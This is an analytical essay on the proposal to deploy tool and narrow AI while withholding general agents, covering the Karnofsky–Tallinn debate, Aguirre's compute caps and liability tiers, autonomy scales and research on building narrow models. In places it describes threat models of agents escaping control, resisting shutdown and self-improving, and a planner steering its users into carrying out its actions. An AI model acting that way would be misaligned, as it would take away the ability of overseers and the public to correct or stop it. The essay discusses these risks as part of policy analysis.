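# Deploying narrow and tool AI while withholding general agents

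## The plan and the argument for it

AlphaFold, built by the company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. A biologist then decides what, if anything, to do with the prediction. A drug company might instead want a system that it could tell to find a treatment for a disease. That system would pick the proteins to study, order the chemicals, pay the contractors and change course when an approach failed, without anyone approving each step. Both kinds of system could speed up medicine. Some researchers and campaigners want leading AI developers, or the states that host them, to build many systems of the first kind and not to build the second. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew much the same contrast at a forum in Seoul in 2026, between protein folding and a "drop-in employee" that can learn and do many different jobs inside an organisation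 (Viet Nam News, 2026).

### Models, agents and general agents

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model scores well on some task. A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. To make an agent, developers add ordinary software that feeds the model's outputs back to it and lets it run programs, send messages or spend money. The resulting system chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

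A general agent acts by itself and is highly capable across most kinds of cognitive work. A bot that bids in online auctions by itself is an agent, but it can do nothing else. A chatbot may answer questions on almost any subject while leaving every action to the person who asked.

The worry about such systems starts with how developers train them. Developers define a score, and training finds whatever set of numbers does well on it, so nobody writes down the steps the system should follow. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*, the fullest statement of the plan so far, that a system's resulting goals may be only indirectly related to that score. This matters less in a narrow system, which is capable in a single domain and cannot do much outside it. A top chess program makes moves that its programmers could not have predicted, but it only plays chess. With a general system,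 the kinds of things it may do are unpredictable too, and if it is also an agent, it has the means to do them.

Aguirre expects that a general agent's owner could not always switch it off, which could turn an unintended goal from a nuisance into a disaster. An agent more capable than the best human experts would work much faster than the people watching it and would have every incentive to improve itself further, so he concludes that no one could meaningfully control it. He states this forecast more confidently than his evidence allows, but the stakes are so high that the case for restraint can hold even if the forecast is somewhat doubtful. He also argues that an obedient general agent would be dangerous, because it would give enormous power to whichever company or government it obeyed.

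### What the plan would stop, and what it would not

Under this plan, a developer or state that is ahead of its rivals builds tool AI and narrow systems as well as it can, and withholds general agents, meaning that it chooses not to build them. Tool AI is AI that computes an answer, plan or design and leaves the decision and the action to a person. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely, and his table of AI types counts some agents as Tool AI if they are narrow and controllable. This looser usage makes the plan easier to carry out, but it also makes it harder to tell which systems the plan allows.

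Aguirre still wants companies to make coding assistants, research tools and scientific models. The sample rule in his essay would cap the computation used to train any one model at 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, about fifty times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. This cap would limit how capable a model can become but would not stop anyone from turning a permitted model into an agent, so he adds strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy (acting without a person approving the steps), high generality (a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive. Yampolskiy likewise told his audience in Seoul that he wanted as little regulation of narrow tools as possible.

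A developer could instead build a general agent and let only its own staff or a few trusted customers use it. The agent could still do something harmful inside the company, or somebody could steal it. Aguirre thinks any AI capability will probably spread in the long run, because it is software and people find it useful. Withholding avoids both risks, but the developer also gives up the use of the agent, so the argument depends heavily on the value of tools.

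Another alternative is to solve alignment first, by working out how to make an agent reliably do what people want before building it. In his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky doubted that this could succeed on the first attempt. He imagined a team that had a formal argument for the safety of a vastly superhuman agent and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it. He still put the chance of catastrophe at over 90% if the team switched the agent on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this number.

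The plan gives alignment research more time. Its supporters disagree about what should happen afterwards. Aguirre would let humanity decide later, with better science and institutions, whether to build more powerful and independent systems. Yampolskiy says nobody should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone knows how to control it. He does not believe anyone can control it, so he accepts that his position is in effect a ban.

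The plan is usually meant for a leader, because only an actor with a lead can forgo a capability without being overtaken at once. If the company in fourth place gives up general agents, the three ahead of it will still build them. Aguirre's example of a first step therefore gives the lead role to the United States. Its government would ask every company that is based there, does business there or uses chips made there to stop training runs above the cap, and would press other countries to do the same. If those countries refused, it might lift the pause. I expect any real government would insist on that option, so the leader's restraint depends heavily on what its rivals do.

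### How the idea developed

The proposal grew out of a disagreement about the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make future AI "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, was assessing the institute. In the emails that make up most of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, why a very capable AI could not work like Google Maps, which he noted does not drive the car. The user would state a goal. The program would go through the possible actions, predict the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, score the outcomes and report the action that scored best.

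Tallinn replied that turning such a program into an agent would be rather trivial. Someone would only need to add a loop that repeatedly queries the program for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that queries the program about which data to send over the internet to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. He also argued that competition would push groups with rival systems to minimize the time theirs spent waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, since whoever switched on such a system first could use it to design decisive weapons, and a week's head start would probably be enough. This answer is not reassuring, because the owner escapes the pressure to build an agent by defeating everyone else first.

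The two also discussed whether teams of people equipped with narrow AI might become powerful enough to delay or block the arrival of fully general AI. Tallinn thought this was a real possibility but put its probability significantly below 50%. One of his reasons was that a narrow system leaves its owner open to attack in every domain where the system is incompetent.

Karnofsky's 2012 post made the idea public and described tools and agents as programs that differ in one step. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the display whenever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and that nearly all existing software already worked that way.

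He also addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun other teams. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories, so the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This argument succeeds as a criticism of the institute, but it does not show that teams would not race to build agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. According to a short entry on the forum LessWrong, he argued that tools raise similar difficulties of specification and safety, and that few leading thinkers about general AI had proposed them.

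In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) added an economic argument for the idea, that a growing collection of AI services could supply general intelligence without a general agent at the centre. In 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Aguirre published his essay in March of that year.

Also in 2025, the non-profit Foresight Institute released two scenarios for the years to 2035, one of which describes a world that has chosen tool AI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews with economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, including Aguirre. It explores whether advanced but controllable systems with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits people expect from general AI. Foresight offered both scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions,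 and set up public forecasting questions on their milestones.

Nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term, according to a passage that one reader quoted under the launch announcement. The same reader had run a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which one of 39 respondents chose a ban on AI agents. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the survey option implied a permanent ban, while the project's side replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as a temporary arrangement that kept the option of general AI open. Neither group was close to a representative sample, so the findings suggest at most that support depends heavily on whether the restraint is temporary.

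*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought the preference for tools into mainstream politics. Its signatories include Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, and some 900 other people and more than 300 organisations. It favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

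The declaration restricts agents less than the plan does. It would require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is not obvious, and it would ban any system designed to be able to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. A general agent that passed the review and avoided those designs would be allowed. In a poll published alongside the declaration, 80% of 1,004 likely American voters chose human control with strong oversight and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The poll doesn't show support for withholding general agents either, because a voter who wanted well-supervised general agents would have chosen the first option.

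### The argument in five premises

The supporters put the case in different ways, but the version that relies on the usefulness of tools has five parts:

1. A usable line separates tools from general agents.
2. Developers can build useful systems on the tool side of the line, and those systems stay there.
3. Tools yield most of the value that general agents would yield.
4. Tools protect their owner against other people's agents.
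5. Too little reason therefore remains for the leader, or for its rivals, to build general agents.

Karnofsky's display-or-execute distinction tries to draw a line between tools and agents, and Tallinn's loop is the obvious threat to it. Even a clear line is no use if anyone can quickly turn a tool into an agent. Aguirre concedes in a note that greatly increasing any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. His suggestions include training systems to be deliberately weak at planning, and using mathematical proof to guarantee properties such as a working off-switch. He calls the proof approach very ambitious and says it can currently handle only quite short programs and simple properties.

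Aguirre claims that people can have "(almost) everything" they want from AI without general agents. He argues that physics already has physicists, and that they need better instruments. He quotes the economist Michael Webb's opinion that GPT-4-generation language models alone could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. He accepts that cures for disease would take longer, and considers this a real drawback.

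One economic result cited in the essay weakens Aguirre's case, though. In modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators, automating more and more parts of people's jobs raises both productivity and wages up to a point, after which wages collapse while productivity keeps rising. Aguirre concludes that stopping short of general AI secures the productivity and saves the wages, but stopping there would give up the later productivity gains. Workers might gladly make that trade, but the companies deciding what to build would not, because they hoped to sell the replacement for those workers.

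The value gap is the difference between what general agents would yield and what tools would yield. It can be large even if tools provide "most of the value". If, for illustration, general agents would add $10 trillion a year to the world economy and tools would add $9 trillion, tools would supply nine-tenths of the benefit, but the remaining $1 trillion a year would still be available to whoever deployed general agents anyway.

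Defence matters to the argument because a government with no interest in the extra trillion might still build general agents for fear of falling behind a rival that has them. Aguirre proposes a national programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, which would use AI tools to rewrite existing software in provably secure form and would build controls into AI chips. Tallinn's point that narrow systems are vulnerable outside their domains applies here, since an attacker can choose which domain to attack.

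Aguirre has a second argument for the conclusion that does not depend on the value of tools. He says general agents would absorb power rather than grant it, so a state that wins the race gains nothing worth having. Anyone who accepted this would have little reason to build them, however large the value gap. But the argument only works on people who already believe that general agents are uncontrollable, and it will not persuade a rival government that trusts its own engineers. Because Aguirre does not leave the outcome to persuasion or incentives, his plan also includes computing caps, liability and eventually an international inspectorate. The less good tools weaken the motives for building general agents, the more his plan would depend on those rules.

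## What separates a tool from a general agent

A rule against general agents must distinguish them from tools in a way that a developer can apply before building a system and an inspector can check afterwards. The simplest candidate is Karnofsky's 2012 distinction between a tool, which displays the best action it has found, and an agent, which carries that action out.

### Showing an answer or acting on it

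Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument in full. Maps scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky accepted that an outsider could describe Maps as pursuing a goal, since one can fit a goal to any behaviour. But no single quantity drives the whole program, so he saw no reason for it to trick anyone.

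The same program can often work as either a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and Karnofsky noted that it could instead list its top candidate answers with a score for each. This makes the distinction easy to understand, but it also supports Tallinn's point that a tool is only a small step from an agent.

Gathering information is an awkward case, because searching for data is itself an action. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed, though it can recommend collecting more and explain why. He would also allow a small, predetermined set of safe actions, such as Google queries, and let people stop reviewing particular data-gathering steps once these had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it means that a tool could gradually gain autonomy without anyone deciding to build an agent.

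The definition assumes that programmers can separate the calculating step from what follows it. In Google Maps they can, because they wrote both. Karnofsky was not highly confident that all intelligence can be divided this way, and language models give some reason for doubt, since their calculations run through billions of numbers that nobody can read. An inspector can still check whether the output has to go through a person before it affects the world, and most later definitions rely on some version of that check.

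Two years after Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided very capable AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools in his book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a health ministry uses AI to stop disease outbreaks. An oracle only answers questions, so it would tell the ministry which vaccine to make. A genie would make the vaccine on command, then wait for the next command. A sovereign acts autonomously and might start making the vaccine before the ministry noticed the outbreak. Tools, in Bostrom's sense, are programs like Google Maps that have no goals of their own.

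Bostrom did not think tools were clearly safe. According to the *Plot Summary* from the study guide SuperSummary, he warned that a powerful search inside a tool could discover dangerous solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behaviour. He also thought an openly agent-like design could make a system easier to predict.

A genie is an agent under Karnofsky's definition because it executes commands. It stops after each one, but this helps less when the command is larger. A genie told to "win the war" has nearly everything left to decide, while little is left to decide when the command is "book me a flight."

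Oracles are hard to tell apart from tools by their outputs, because a well-behaved oracle and a tool both print an answer and stop. Karnofsky objected that the oracles he had read about were agents locked in a box, or agents carefully designed with the goal of answering helpfully, while his tool had no goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman oracle that already exists in a narrow field. It also reports Bostrom's view that whoever can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI. If he is right, a developer with an excellent general oracle who withheld general agents would be doing so by choice, not for lack of ability.

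### Narrow does not mean passive

Aguirre grades systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He considers systems that are high in all three the most dangerous, and when he wrote in March 2025, he thought only humans had that combination. He considers AI systems with just one of the properties the least troublesome. An auction bot has only autonomy. A small language model is general, but it is weak and does not act by itself. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, excels at just one game. He expects systems with two of the properties to be more useful and to need much more management.

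Karnofsky's line concerns only autonomy. People often use "narrow AI" and "tool AI" as if they meant the same thing, but a system can be either one without being the other:

| | Leaves the action to a person | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable in one domain** | AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape | A self-driving car carries a passenger across a city |
| **Capable across most cognitive work** | A chatbot without tools drafts a contract, a proof or a diagnosis | An artificial employee runs a company and nobody approves its steps |

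The plan would withhold only the artificial employee, so it depends most on the boundary between the chatbot and the employee. That boundary is also the easiest to cross. Turning a protein predictor into a chatbot takes a new model and an enormous amount of computing, but turning the chatbot into something like the employee may take only a scaffold, the ordinary software that developers add to a model to make an agent.

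The boundary between narrow and general AI is also somewhat blurry. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. Developers trying to make a narrow agent reliable may therefore end up making it more general.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can support regulation. In principle, a law could specify the level on such a scale at which a tool becomes an agent.

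Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade a system by the role that its user still plays. They argue that developers choose this role and that the system's capability does not by itself determine it. To show this, they imagine one system whose model and software stay fixed, and at each level of autonomy they ask it to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

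At level 1 the user is an operator. She opens the browser, decides what to read and downloads the data, while the system suggests search terms, summarises reports when she asks and completes her code. A level 2 system drafts a plan for her to edit, and they then divide the work as collaborators, though she can take over at any time. At level 3 the system leads. It plans and works over a long period and consults her about which literature to explore and whether the sources are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take direct control.

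*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the scale and describes the user's role at the two highest levels. The level 4 user is an approver, whom the system contacts only for permission in specified risky situations. The level 5 user is an observer, who can only monitor the system.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an older one by Morris and colleagues, which uses "consultant" differently. In the older scale, "AI as a consultant" takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the human is the consultant and the AI is in charge. A law that used these terms would therefore need to adopt their definitions too.

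Their scale has a more serious gap for anyone who wants to keep people in control. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system so that the scale covers groups of agents that give one another work. A system could therefore be at level 1, obeying its operator at every step, with no person involved. A rule based on the scale would have to require a human user.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also grade autonomy, but as one of four dimensions. The others are generality, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), and goal complexity. Goal complexity rises from pursuing a single aim directly, to breaking a large aim into smaller ones, to generating new goals without limit.

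Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score, from 0 to 5, combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it works in. In a "mediated" environment, a system affects the world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. A system with comprehensive impact scores 4 in a mediated environment and 5 if it acts directly on physical things. Karnofsky's whole distinction depends on the human intermediary, but here it lowers the score by only one point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these weights provisional, and a different weighting could restore the gap between tools and agents. Still, the score counts the effects of advice, which people tend to ignore.

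They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its scaffold and surroundings. An inspector who examined only the model could not tell whether it was a tool or part of an agent.

### Six hard cases

The table below applies three of the definitions to systems that people already use or could easily imagine. Aguirre classifies self-driving cars and trading bots as autonomous, and GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor strongly intelligent. The other entries follow from the published definitions.

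| System | Karnofsky | Strong properties under Aguirre's definitions | User's role on Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Agent | Autonomy, and intelligence if it drives as well as an expert | Approver or observer |
| Trading program | Agent | Autonomy, and intelligence if it matches expert traders | Observer |
| Chatbot without tools | Tool | Generality, often intelligence, possibly autonomy | Operator |
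| Research assistant that searches the web for an hour | Tool, if its searches come from a safe, fixed set of actions | Generality, often intelligence, probably autonomy | Consultant, approver or observer |
| Coding system whose every command a person approves | Close to a tool | Intelligence, and autonomy if the approval step is easy to remove | Operator or collaborator |
| Planner whose plans people always follow | Tool | Intelligence, perhaps generality, autonomy unclear | Operator on paper |

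A self-driving car is clearly an agent, but it is also narrow. Aguirre would therefore leave it under existing car regulation, whereas a ban based only on Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents would prohibit it. The same applies to a program that makes trades on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The second has no obvious place in their three environments (simulated, mediated and physical), because the market is real, no person passes on the program's orders, and it never touches a physical object.

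The definitions disagree more about chatbots. Under Karnofsky's, a chatbot is a tool because it prints text and stops. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include a stand-alone version of ChatGPT among the four "agentic" systems they profile. Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks without significant human oversight or "can easily be made to" do so. GPT-4 did not qualify, but a more capable chatbot might if someone could turn it into a working agent with a few hours of programming. It could then count as a general agent even before anyone did that programming.

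Karnofsky's allowance for safe data-gathering probably covers the research assistant, because reading web pages changes little in the world and a person decides what to do with the final report. But over an hour the assistant decides which sources to trust, which leads to drop and when to stop, and its user doesn't see it make these decisions. Even a search request sends data to someone else's computer, which was the kind of action in Tallinn's loop. Aguirre's table lists "AI-powered research tools" as Tool AI, but a note elsewhere in his essay describes OpenAI's Deep Research, which does the same job, as a strong move towards autonomous agents.

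The developer's choice matters most for the coding system. Feng and colleagues say that even a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. That is right as long as the user reads what she approves. Suppose she stops 97% of harmful commands and her mistakes are independent. If the system proposes twenty harmful commands, she has only about a 54% chance of stopping them all. She might do better reviewing fewer, larger decisions, but the system would then do more between reviews. The approval step may also be just a setting that users can turn off, in which case the developer has built an agent and is relying on users to keep the setting on.

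A planner that only displays plans passes Karnofsky's test, even if people always follow them. *Tools versus agents*, a forum essay, explains why that might not be enough. Even if the planner has no preferences, its plans can favour using it in particular ways in future. For example, a plan for reorganising a company might work best if the managers come back for instructions every morning. If they always do, the planner and the managers together make up an agent, with the managers carrying out its actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score would reflect this danger, unlike Karnofsky's distinction. Inspecting the software could not show whether the planner is part of such an agent, because that depends on whether the managers ever refuse its instructions.

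The definitions mostly agree about narrow systems but disagree about general ones, which are the plan's main concern. This weakens the first premise but does not refute it, because lawmakers often use a measurable proxy to regulate things they cannot define precisely.

### Writing the line into a rule

Aguirre chose computing power because inspectors can count it. He would cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and running a system at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Developers would have to report anything above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training or 10<sup>18</sup> a second in use. The training count includes preparing the data and any later fine-tuning. If a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training counts toward the small model's total, so developers could not evade the cap by copying a banned model's abilities into a small one.

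Today's narrow scientific models would fall far below the cap on training compute. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took a 100,000th of the compute used for GPT-4, which puts it about five million times below the cap. But the cap has no exemption for narrow models, so a model that only forecast the weather would be illegal if its training used 10<sup>28</sup> operations. An agent built from a permitted general model would still be legal if it ran slowly enough.

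It is hard to say how slowly a system would run under the running cap. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second to handle text at human speed, so the cap would allow a single system to do the work of 10,000 to 100,000 such models at once. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, needed about 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to solve a set of visual puzzles as fast as people do, so the cap would allow only one model of that kind. A regulator would need to know how each system used its computing to know what the cap permitted.

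The caps would also become less restrictive over time as models came to need less computing. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, general models would need nearly a hundred times less computing after five years, and one that now needs 10<sup>29</sup> operations would fit under the cap. He accepts that computing is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks that unless the cap were quite low, it would probably not stop a general agent powerful enough to disrupt society.

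He therefore adds risk tiers based on his three properties. The higher ones require a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
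| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The tiers come closer to the real concern than a count of operations does, but somebody has to judge what "strong" means. Aguirre rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games, as both general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2. Strangely, a game-playing program would then need independent audits, while AlphaFold would not even have to register. A general agent below the caps is legal if its developer can supply the guarantees. Nobody can supply them today, so in practice RT-3 would work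 as a ban, though a developer could still try to argue that it had met the requirements.

Aguirre thinks liability would apply sooner, because legislators could clarify it before regulators had worked out detailed standards. Under strict liability, developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for a system would be liable for the harm, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could order dangerous work to stop.

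A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability with a system that was weak, narrow, passive, provably controllable or small, where "small" means at least ten times below the caps. Aguirre defines a passive system as one that has very little ability to act without direct human control "even under modest modification". This answers Tallinn's objection, since a developer could not call a system passive if a simple loop would make it an agent. But a highly capable chatbot would probably fail the test too, so its developer would face strict liability whether it sold the chatbot as a tool or as an agent. The developer would have little legal reason to leave the scaffold off, although it could expect fewer claims for the tool if tools do less harm.

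Liability also works only on those whom a court can reach and who can pay. A government building a general agent for its army has little to fear from a lawsuit, and no company could compensate anyone for a global catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale harm.

A ban on superintelligence can exempt narrow systems by how it defines superintelligence. Aguirre defines it as AI that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains, so a ban would not cover AlphaFold, however far it outperformed human biologists. But the ban would also not cover a general agent that matched human experts, or one that beat them in most fields but not all. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has the same problem, which is one reason its ban covers less than the plan would. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a separate proposal that relies on categorical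 prohibitions and would route all frontier AI development through one international body.

The exemption for narrow systems in Aguirre's liability rules is more explicit. It covers a system with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that its developer specifically designed and trained it for. A self-driving car fits this description well. A different design, which he expects under a computing cap, fits less easily. Developers might spend half of a permitted training budget on general ability and half on a narrower range of tasks, producing a system that is superhuman in its specialty and nearly human elsewhere. They could truthfully say that they had designed it for the specialty, but anyone who wanted an agent could still use its general ability.

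Some narrow systems should not get an exemption. Aguirre would probably move an expert system for virology to a higher tier, even if it were narrow and passive. The system would not need to act to be dangerous, because someone could use its answers to make a dangerous virus.

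## Specialised models and where general models have overtaken them

Building narrow systems is a more dependable way to avoid deploying a general agent than building a chatbot without a scaffold, because a scaffold cannot turn a narrow system into a general agent. But a drug company will not choose a narrow system if a general model does the same job better, and which of them does it better varies a lot from one science to another.

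### Ways to make a narrow model

The most direct method is to train a model from scratch on data from one domain, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. The training data includes no legal textbooks or programming manuals, so the model has no knowledge of other domains for anyone to elicit later.

Other methods start from a general model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" on chosen material. The student copies the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer, which provide more information than the right answer alone. In pruning, the developer deletes the parts of the general model that matter least for the wanted task, then trains the remainder briefly to repair the damage. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Filtering instead removes unwanted material from the data before training begins.

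Filtering training data can work well against one well-defined danger. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of medium-sized language models. The models kept their other abilities and resisted relearning the missing subject, even after 10,000 steps of further training on it, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They were still general models that lacked knowledge of one subject. To make a narrow model this way, a developer would have to filter out nearly everything, which amounts to training from scratch on one domain.

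In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that most domain-specific models are general models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on material from the domain. Fine-tuning improves a model's performance in the domain but doesn't make the model narrow. If a firm sold a fine-tuned model as a legal assistant, its customers would still have a general model.

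### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Michaud and colleagues studied when training on a single domain is enough, and some of their results were unfavourable to narrow systems. Tegmark, a co-author, had no reason to look for such results, since he helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tool AI.

They used an artificial task, which let them decide exactly how its skills depended on one another. The network receives a string of 64 "task bits", each 0 or 1, and four "control bits" that indicate which puzzle to solve. Each of the four simple puzzles has its own hidden set of four positions in the string, and the correct answer is whether those positions hold an odd or an even number of 1s. When all four control bits are on, the network has to solve a composite puzzle, where the answer is whether all 16 positions together hold an odd or an even number of 1s. The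 network is given only the inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn which positions count.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple puzzles and the composite one, so only a fifth of the examples concerned the composite puzzle. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the composite puzzle, typically needing no more than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

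The arithmetic of the puzzle explains most of this. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Even a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the answer when it is 1. Training therefore gives the network no reward until it has found all 16.

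A network that can already solve the simple puzzles only has to combine its four answers, because the 16 bits contain an odd number of 1s exactly when an odd number of the four groups do. As one explanation, Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer works out the simple answers and the second combines them. This fits their finding that networks with two such layers learned the composite puzzle much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably (27 out of 40 against 19).

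Something similar may happen with real skills. A model that should only draft contracts might first have to learn ordinary language, some arithmetic and roughly how businesses work. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why large general models are so good at many narrow tasks. They also warn that their puzzle is fairly contrived and that nobody knows how strong the effect is elsewhere. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from broad text data.

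The "broad" data in the experiment consisted of four closely related puzzles, so the result is less discouraging for narrow AI than it first appears. A developer who knows what a skill depends on could supply just those prerequisites. A chemistry model, for example, may need physics but not Roman history. This is much harder for work such as managing a research project, which might require a large part of what educated people know.

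### Cutting a general model down

A developer that cannot avoid broad training could train a general model and then keep only the part it wants to sell. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of puzzles. They removed neurons one at a time to see how much each mattered for the first family, deleted those that mattered least, and briefly retrained the rest.

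The two skills were often entangled. After the researchers had pruned as much of the network as they could without ruining the wanted skill, a little retraining could often restore some of the unwanted one. How much returned varied with the random seed used in training. Pruning permanently removed the unwanted skill from some networks, but a developer could not have relied on this.

The researchers had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted puzzles while minimising L + λ Σ‖θ<sub>g</sub>‖. Here L is the network's error, θ<sub>g</sub> stands for all the numbers attached to neuron g, ‖θ<sub>g</sub>‖ is their overall size, and λ sets how heavily size counts. A neuron adds to the total unless all its numbers are zero, so training tends to zero out all the numbers of neurons that the wanted skill does not need. After this training, the researchers could not recover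 the unwanted skill, no matter how many neurons they deleted.

Pruning also did well on more realistic tasks. Pruning a larger network produced a small one that recognises handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, using fewer neurons and fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model that Meta gives away, and retrained it on Python code. They tentatively found that, for a given size and amount of new data, the resulting model predicted Python code better than models distilled from a larger Llama model or trained from scratch. The comparison leaves out the resources Meta had already used to train the general model.

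One result from the Python test suggests that skills may be hard to extract cleanly. After retraining, models that had lost random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts least relevant to Python. If there were separate "Python neurons" and "non-Python neurons", choosing which parts to remove should have helped. Michaud and colleagues note that their method was simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. They also did not measure what the pruned digit and language models could do outside their specialties. The Python models were smaller, but how narrow they were is unknown.

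For some products, then, the cheapest way to build a narrow model is to derive it from a general one, and for a few there may be no other way. A developer following the plan would have to train the general model or get it from someone else, protect it from theft, and refrain from adding a scaffold. The plan allows this, but the developer would then have most of what it needs to build a general agent. Under Aguirre's cap, even a small medical model would be illegal if the developer had distilled it from a teacher model above the limit.

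### Proteins and weather

Biology shows how good a model can be without broad training. Before 2021, programs predicted the shapes of proteins with up to 60% accuracy. AlphaFold 2 reached almost 90%, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. The model lines up a protein's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms and uses their similarities and differences to work out the structure. A collaboration that includes Google DeepMind has since added almost two million predicted protein complexes (several proteins fitted together) to AlphaFold's public database.

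Specialised systems were still winning at protein structure prediction in November 2026. Researchers have compared their methods at an international competition every two years since 1994. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places at the seventeenth competition, in Rome. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of their structures. The news came from the supercomputing centre and focused on the events its team had won, but first place in a shared competition is still better evidence than a developer's own benchmark.

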